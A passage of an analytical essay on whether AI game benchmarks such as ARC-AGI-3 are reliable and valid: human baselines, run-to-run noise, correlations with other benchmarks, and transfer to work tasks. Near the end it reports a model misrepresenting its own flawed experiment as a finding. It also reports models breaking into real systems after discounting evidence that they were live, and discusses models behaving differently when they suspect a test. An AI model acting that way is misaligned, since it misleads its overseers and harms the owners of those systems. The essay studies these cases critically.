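The gap between the two highest reasoning settings, 62.7% and 59.3%, is exactly the size we would expect from noise. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

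n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 2.4 and d = 3.4, n is about eight. Eight runs of both settings would cost about $507,000, which is a lot to pay to find out whether the highest setting is slightly better than the one below it.

Repeating only some of the games would be a cheaper compromise. Astra's run at the highest setting cost about $475 per game, so playing ten games four more times would cost about $19,000. This wouldn't be enough to tell whether small score differences are real, but it would allow noise to be estimated from Astra's own runs instead of another agent's.

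### How ARC Prize tested people

The scores in ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how many actions people needed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants attempted about nine games, once each, in a 90-minute session. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Players got the same brief instructions as the models.

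About ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them independently completed every level, and the developers revised and retested games that failed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a similar rule for ARC Prize's previous puzzles let in some very hard ones by chance. Suppose only one person in ten can finish a certain game. The probability that at least two of ten testers finish it is

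1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%.

Revising a game may make it clearer, but each new test also gives it another chance to pass by luck.

ARC Prize has published the human results for the 25 public games, though it gives the number of participants as 458 and doesn't explain the difference. These six games show the range.

| Game | Players | Players who finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
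| sc25 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

In total, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. OpenAI estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that at least two people solved each one. It doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game, or even most of them. With about nine games per session, the study also couldn't show whether any one person can solve all 135.

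The 42% is also an uncertain estimate of human ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players gave up long before the time limit. A bonus larger than the $5 paid per solved game might have kept them trying. Some unsuccessful players came close to finishing. In bp35, for example, only two players completed all nine levels, but four others completed eight.

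The exclusions shift the figure in the opposite direction. The researchers removed a small number of sessions in which people rushed through many games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus. They also counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. Both rules are reasonable for measuring what people can do when they try, but they remove some failures from the human results, while a model that gives up early scores zero.

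### What happens when only finishers count

For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Suppose ten people play a level, and six finish in 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 100 actions while four never finish. The baseline is 40, the slower of the middle two finishers. If we count all ten players and rank the four who failed last, the middle two took 60 and 100 actions, so the baseline would be 100. An agent that takes 80 actions would get 25% for the level with a baseline of 40 and full marks with a baseline of 100. If only four people had finished, there would be no median for the whole group, because the middle two players would both have failed.

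The selection is strongest on later levels, because only people who passed the earlier ones can reach them. These levels also count most towards the score. In the game su15, 13 people played but only three got past level 4, so the baselines for the last five levels each depend on three people.

ARC Prize leaves players who don't finish out of the median because they have no action count to include. The two-solver rule is meant to guarantee that every game can be finished by someone without training, so that a model can't fail because a game is impossible. ARC Prize's documentation describes the resulting median as "typical proficient human performance". This is a sensible standard for competent play on a first attempt, but, as the word "proficient" implies, it doesn't describe the average person.

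momom2, the LessWrong contributor who also criticised the efficiency formula, calls the launch comparison of "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get a striking result. The comparison was certainly lopsided, since it set the combined successes of about ten people per game against a single model's efficiency score. On the public games, an average person would have been nearer 48% than 100%. That is still far above 1%, so the conclusion that people were much better in March 2026 holds.

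The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, which also makes later AI results more impressive. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and its lead would be larger if the baseline included all the players.

*VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness, describes two other tests that define human performance differently. In AI GameStore, a score of 100 is the median score of everyone who played the game, including people who did badly. Baby Vision, a test of visual perception, uses the average accuracy of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. "Human level" therefore refers to a different group and a different measure on each of the three tests.

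### What others need to repeat a result

To repeat an interactive evaluation, another team needs much more than the name of the model and its score. A useful report would state:

- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the temperature
- the harness code, with the full prompt, its language, and any tools or memory features
- the list of games with their version numbers, and whether their random events were fixed
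- the limits on actions, time and money, and what happens when the agent reaches them
- the number of runs, the spread between them, and the rule for choosing or combining them
- the score for every game, including runs that crashed or that the evaluators excluded
- how many people set the human baseline, how the evaluators recruited and paid them, how many finished, and what happened to the results of those who didn't

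*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* recommends reporting the share of runs that finished, because an average over completed runs can hide frequent crashes. Evaluators can withhold the content of private games and still publish a score for each game under a code name.

Even with all this information, an exact repeat may be impossible. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* recorded identical settings for all ten runs but couldn't rule out that the model's provider had changed something on its servers between runs. If the original team saves the complete trajectories, others can at least check how the agent got its score, even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

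## Does success in games predict success elsewhere?

A game score can be repeatable and still predict nothing outside the game. People who read game scores usually want to know something broader, such as whether an agent can plan, learn or do a job. A score's *construct validity* is how well it supports conclusions like these. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or personality directly and have to infer them from tests.

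### The argument from games to general ability

Ying and colleagues, who built the AI GameStore copies of popular games, make the fullest case that game results can support large claims about an agent's abilities. They argue that people designed games to exercise the abilities they need in life, and that a new game forces the player to learn. On this view, an agent that does well across a wide range of new games would have something close to general intelligence.

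The claim about design rests on the history of play. Many species learn by playing, and people have passed on games such as Go for thousands of years. People rehearse conflicts between several parties in strategy games and social life in role-playing games. Ying and colleagues call the set of all games that people could invent and enjoy the "Multiverse of Human Games". To excel at all of them, a player would need most of the abilities people need to get by in life.

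Games mostly last because people enjoy them, while a lot of important work is slow, dull and hard to score. AI GameStore widens the gap between games and such work by selecting short, simple games with a clear score. These filters are sensible for a test, but they leave out long projects, expertise, and any task where people disagree about what a good result looks like. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 games are all casual digital games.

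In addition to history, they rely on ratings from three people, who scored each game on how much it demands of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning how the game's world works, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Many games demand several of these at once. Models did worst on games that demand a lot of memory, planning and learning how the world works. This is decent evidence that the games exercise varied abilities in people, but weaker evidence about models, because a program may win a "planning" game by a method no person would use, as the replay program for ARC-AGI-3 does.

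ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, players should be judged by how little experience they need to become good at a game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore hides the rules from players and counts their actions.

A new game doesn't always require much learning. AI GameStore describes each game in the prompt and allows two minutes of play, so players have little time to learn, and the test may mostly measure how fast they can apply instructions. Games that require learning over many attempts can produce different results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game. In ARC-AGI-3, however, GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules that it must have either worked out during play or guessed from similar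 games, then used them to win. So some games do make models learn, but the evaluator has to show this for each test.

Whether an agent plays "as efficiently as a human" also depends on whether we count actions or cost. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels, but its cheapest run cost over $300 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost about 0.07 cents per game attempted. The comparison is unfair because the price of a model run includes much more than electricity, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

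The weakest inference is from success in many games to general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so someone who quickly learns ten strange games is probably quick at other things too. This pattern may not hold for models, because developers can train one skill far beyond the rest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence for work on a computer, but he still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

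Ying and colleagues can reply that testing on a wide enough range of games answers this objection. If a system could learn every game that people could invent, including games about contracts and office politics, it would be hard to deny that it had general ability. I think this reply works only for a test that includes all those games, which nobody can run. A hundred casual games are a small and narrow sample of them.

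ARC Prize uses its games for a more limited purpose. It designs each benchmark to find things that people can do and AI can't, a difference it calls the "residual gap". A low score shows that a gap exists, while a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed, and others may remain. ARC Prize therefore calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

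### Do game rankings match other rankings?

*lmgame-Bench* tested whether models that do well in games also do well elsewhere, using eight models from 2024 and 2025 and 20 established benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding, physics, language and puzzles. The researchers first compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. They then tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' results in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. In the last column below, 1 would be a perfect prediction.

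| Game | Most closely related benchmarks | Fit of the prediction (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Mathematics and coding | 0.93 |
| Candy Crush | Coding | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | Language | 0.85 |
| Tetris | Word and pattern puzzles | 0.83 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Left out because scores vary too much | 0.30 |
| 2048 | Word and pattern puzzles | 0.25 |

These results are plausible because Ace Attorney is full of text and Sokoban requires thinking ahead. But eight models are very few for this kind of analysis. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so about five pairs would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no game were related to any benchmark.

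A more serious problem with the predictions is that a formula with five adjustable weights and a constant can fit eight data points well whatever the data are. If the scores in the five subjects were random numbers, an ordinary fit would still explain 5/7 of the variation on average, an r of about 0.85. The published weights are all zero or positive, so the researchers probably didn't allow negative ones, which would make the r expected by chance somewhat lower. Even so, the figures for Candy Crush, Ace Attorney and Tetris are close to what random scores could give.

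Whether a model reasons at length before it replies might also explain much of the Sokoban result. Three of the eight models don't (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o), and they were the only ones to score zero with the harness. Long reasoning also helps with mathematics and coding, so the correlation may show only that reasoning models beat the others at those tasks and at Sokoban.

The researchers also used *matrix factorisation*, which looks for a few hidden features that could account for the whole table of scores. Each model gets an amount of each feature, and each test gets a weight for each feature. Multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results should roughly reproduce the model's score on that test. The researchers associate the four resulting features with language and general knowledge, coding, symbolic puzzles, and physical reasoning. Sokoban, for example,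 draws on the puzzle and physical reasoning features, and Ace Attorney on the language feature. This supports their view that a game combines abilities that other benchmarks test one at a time. But they acknowledge that many different sets of features can reproduce the same table equally well, so the four labels are an interpretation.

Hidden features can also be as ordinary as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind them appears to represent model size. If a game score and a mathematics score each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the game tests mathematical thinking.

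Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size contributes to its abilities, and those abilities produce its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns's model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method did. Applying it to games would require scores from many more than eight language models, as well as their sizes, which companies often keep secret.

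### What a low correlation can mean

Karten and colleagues, who organised the PokéAgent contest, found instead that strength in Pokémon battles was almost unrelated to scores on 49 standard benchmarks. They take this as a sign that battles measure something the benchmarks miss. If they are right, the battles are valuable because they provide information that a test repeating the mathematics ranking would not.

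Noise can produce the same result. Let ρ be the true correlation between two abilities, and let each test have a *reliability*, the correlation we would get between two repetitions of the same test. The correlation we can expect to observe is

r = ρ × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

If the abilities measured by a benchmark and a game have a true correlation of 0.8, but the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the game only 0.3, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.42. With only a handful of models, the observed correlation could easily be near zero. Researchers should therefore run the game twice and check that it ranks the models the same way both times before claiming that it measures a new ability. Super Mario Bros. would probably fail this check because its scores are unstable.

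A repeatable ranking doesn't show that a game measures a new kind of strategic skill, because a test can consistently measure something irrelevant. For example, a rating from Pokémon battles with a short time limit partly measures speed, so the ranking could be the same every time and unrelated to the benchmarks without reflecting any new strategic skill.

A correlation can also be low because the researchers compared the game with the wrong tests. In *lmgame-Bench*, models' results in five subjects hardly predict their ranking in 2048, but that ranking closely matches their results on word and pattern puzzles, which weren't among the five. Without the puzzle comparison, the researchers might have concluded that 2048 tests something unique.

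### Does practice in games help with other tasks?

A correlation can't show whether games and other tasks draw on the same skill, but training can come closer. If practising a game makes a model better at something else, the two must have something in common. In the *lmgame-Bench* training experiment, one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B practised the miniature Tetris mentioned earlier, and another practised a simplified Sokoban. The table shows the model's scores in percent before and after training, including on tasks that aren't games.

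| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
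| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about stacking blocks in a required order. After training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model's score rose by about 15 points on one version of Blocksworld and 20 on another. Its score almost tripled in WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product on a mock website, but remained below 20%.

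I doubt that the model simply became better at planning, because its score hardly changed on the text version of Blocksworld, which involves the same kind of planning. Perhaps it learned to read positions laid out like a game board. The gain in WebShop may have come simply from learning to keep to the format and give valid commands, which training on any task with many turns could teach a small model. The researchers used the same prompt format in training and testing, which makes this more likely. They could test this by training a second copy of the model for just as long on a non-game task with many turns.

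The researchers write that the training did not transfer to mathematics and coding. The score on database queries fell by 7.5 points after training on Sokoban and by 5.2 after Tetris, which shows that narrow training can damage other skills. If a model has practised games heavily, its game score may therefore overstate its ability elsewhere, even if the practice helped it with some related tasks.

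The experiment used one small model from 2024. A larger model that already plans well may have less to gain from Sokoban, so a replication should include models of several sizes and repeat the training from different starting points.

### Game scores beside work tasks

By autumn 2026, the leading models had done well enough in games for a more direct comparison with paid work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score is the share of requirements it meets on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model.

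In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In ARC-AGI-3, the same model had worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and checked its predictions against what happened.

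In a closed puzzle game, an agent with a wrong theory soon reaches a level it can't open, but in the pilot experiment Astra got no feedback from the environment that its conclusion was wrong. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that depends on judgement. Most games are clearly defined too, so success in them may predict success in the first kind of work much better than in the second.

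Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But in the same newsletter, they answered "not yet" when considering whether AI could automate Epoch's work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. Here are the two models' results on the real-work tasks and on ARC-AGI-3.

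| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| Epoch's work tasks | 65% | 82% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's results show that a model can get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still not be able to do an office job to a professional standard.

Comparing two models can't show whether game scores predict work scores. The models can only finish in the same order on both tests or in opposite orders, and chance would produce either result half the time. Here the result also depends on the harness. With the adapter, the model that scored higher on games scored lower on work, but with the Standard harness Fable 5.2 came first on both. The adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they could hardly predict a 17-point gap on another test. With five models, the two orders would match perfectly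 by chance only once in 120 times, so a match would be much stronger evidence.

Games miss this gap, and so does the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it, so the index would have predicted about equal performance at work. It may miss the gap because averaging hides different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trailed it by three in software engineering.

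Professional work also takes more than one ability. GDPx is a set of 206 professional tasks in areas such as law, finance, chip design and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported at the start of November that the best model scored only 12%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weakness in software engineering. The other test of professional work puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so no single game score could predict both rankings.

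Epoch's scores also need careful interpretation. Its researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks is reasonable if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but if evaluators keep doing it, the average will stay below 100% however much of the job AI takes over.

Models that scored below 2% on ARC-AGI-3 could already do some paid work. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work on whole freelance projects with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8's work was at least as good as the professional's in 8.3% of projects, and GPT-5.5's in 6.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, the same models scored 1.5% and 0.43%. The two tests use different scales, so the percentages aren't comparable,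 but a client with a suitable project would have been wrong to dismiss these models because of their game scores.

### Does conduct carry over?

An agent that solves a puzzle in a test can solve that puzzle, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Conduct is harder to interpret, because what an agent chooses to do may depend on whether it thinks anyone could get hurt. This was the difficulty with the misconduct in the simulated vending business. Good behaviour there would also be hard to interpret, since the agent might behave well only because it had noticed it was being watched.

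Bad behaviour in a game can be excused as "only a game" only if the agent can tell games from reality. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had been told during security tests that they were in a simulation. A configuration error let them reach real outside systems, and they broke into some. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment.

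These cases show that actions an agent meant for a simulation can affect the real world, even if the agent never decided to do harm there. This makes it harder for evaluators to excuse reckless behaviour when a model recognises that it is being tested. But the cases don't show that the models would have done the same if they had believed the systems were real. The evaluators had falsely told them that the systems weren't real, which partly explains their behaviour. We also can't estimate how often this happens from four incidents without knowing how many agents were in the same position and stopped.

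Good conduct in a game is also hard to interpret. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with a sandbox for running code, ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. This is only mildly reassuring, because Astra could win without breaking out.

Evaluators could test whether an agent behaves differently when it believes its environment is real by running the same safe, closed environment in three versions. The instructions would describe it as a simulation in the first version, describe it as a live system in the second, and say nothing about this in the third. If the agent broke far more rules in the first version, its behaviour in openly labelled games would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. If it broke rules at about the same rate in all three, the games would be more informative, provided the agent believed what it was told. Evaluators would have to check its reasoning for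 doubts, and even then it might suspect a test without writing that down.

The Anthropic cases suggest also measuring how much evidence an agent needs before it stops and asks whether the system is real. An environment could add clues gradually and record when the agent pauses. Ordinary games never test this because a player loses nothing by assuming everything on the screen is part of the game.

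### A validity checklist for ARC-AGI-3

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Almost every paper had a weakness in how it linked the ability being tested to the task, the score and the final claim. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The table applies the review's eight recommendations to ARC-AGI-3.

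| Recommendation | How ARC-AGI-3 does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition with four parts, but no separate score for each part |
| Measure only that ability | Partly: memory and note-taking also affect the score |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Varied games, but all from one studio and in one format |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Hardly applies, since the games are new |
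| Prepare for contamination | 110 private games, but no published test for practice on similar games |
| Use statistics to compare models | One run per setting and no error margins in the Astra report |
| Analyse errors | Good: ARC Prize studies replays and explains specific failures |
| Justify the claim | Clear reasons and stated limits, but little evidence from real tasks |

ARC Prize divides the ability it tests into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. A model that explores badly can get the same score as one that plans badly. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately, which ARC-AGI-3 could do with special versions of its games. One version might state the goal, and another might supply the rules. Comparing an agent's scores on these versions would show which part was limiting its performance.

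ARC-AGI-3 has had the most trouble with the recommendation to measure only the intended ability. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test format and other side skills separately. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, so readers can at least see the effect of memory. Whether memory is a side skill depends on how the intended ability is defined. A person who forgot every thought after each move would be bad at learning games, and we wouldn't call that a flaw in the test.

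Bean and colleagues also apply their list to GSM8K, the school mathematics test in the training experiment above. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, but find its validity less clear when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. Similarly, I think an ARC-AGI-3 score reported with its harness is good evidence of how efficiently an agent learns unfamiliar, predictable puzzle games, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it would learn a trade.

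Researchers could feasibly collect better evidence. Of the benchmarks in the review, 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. ARC Prize already has scores for many models, and researchers could test the same models on work tasks that require learning an unfamiliar system. The comparison would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. Epoch's November comparison covered six models. The models should also come from the same few months, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so mixing old and new ones would make nearly any two tests look related.
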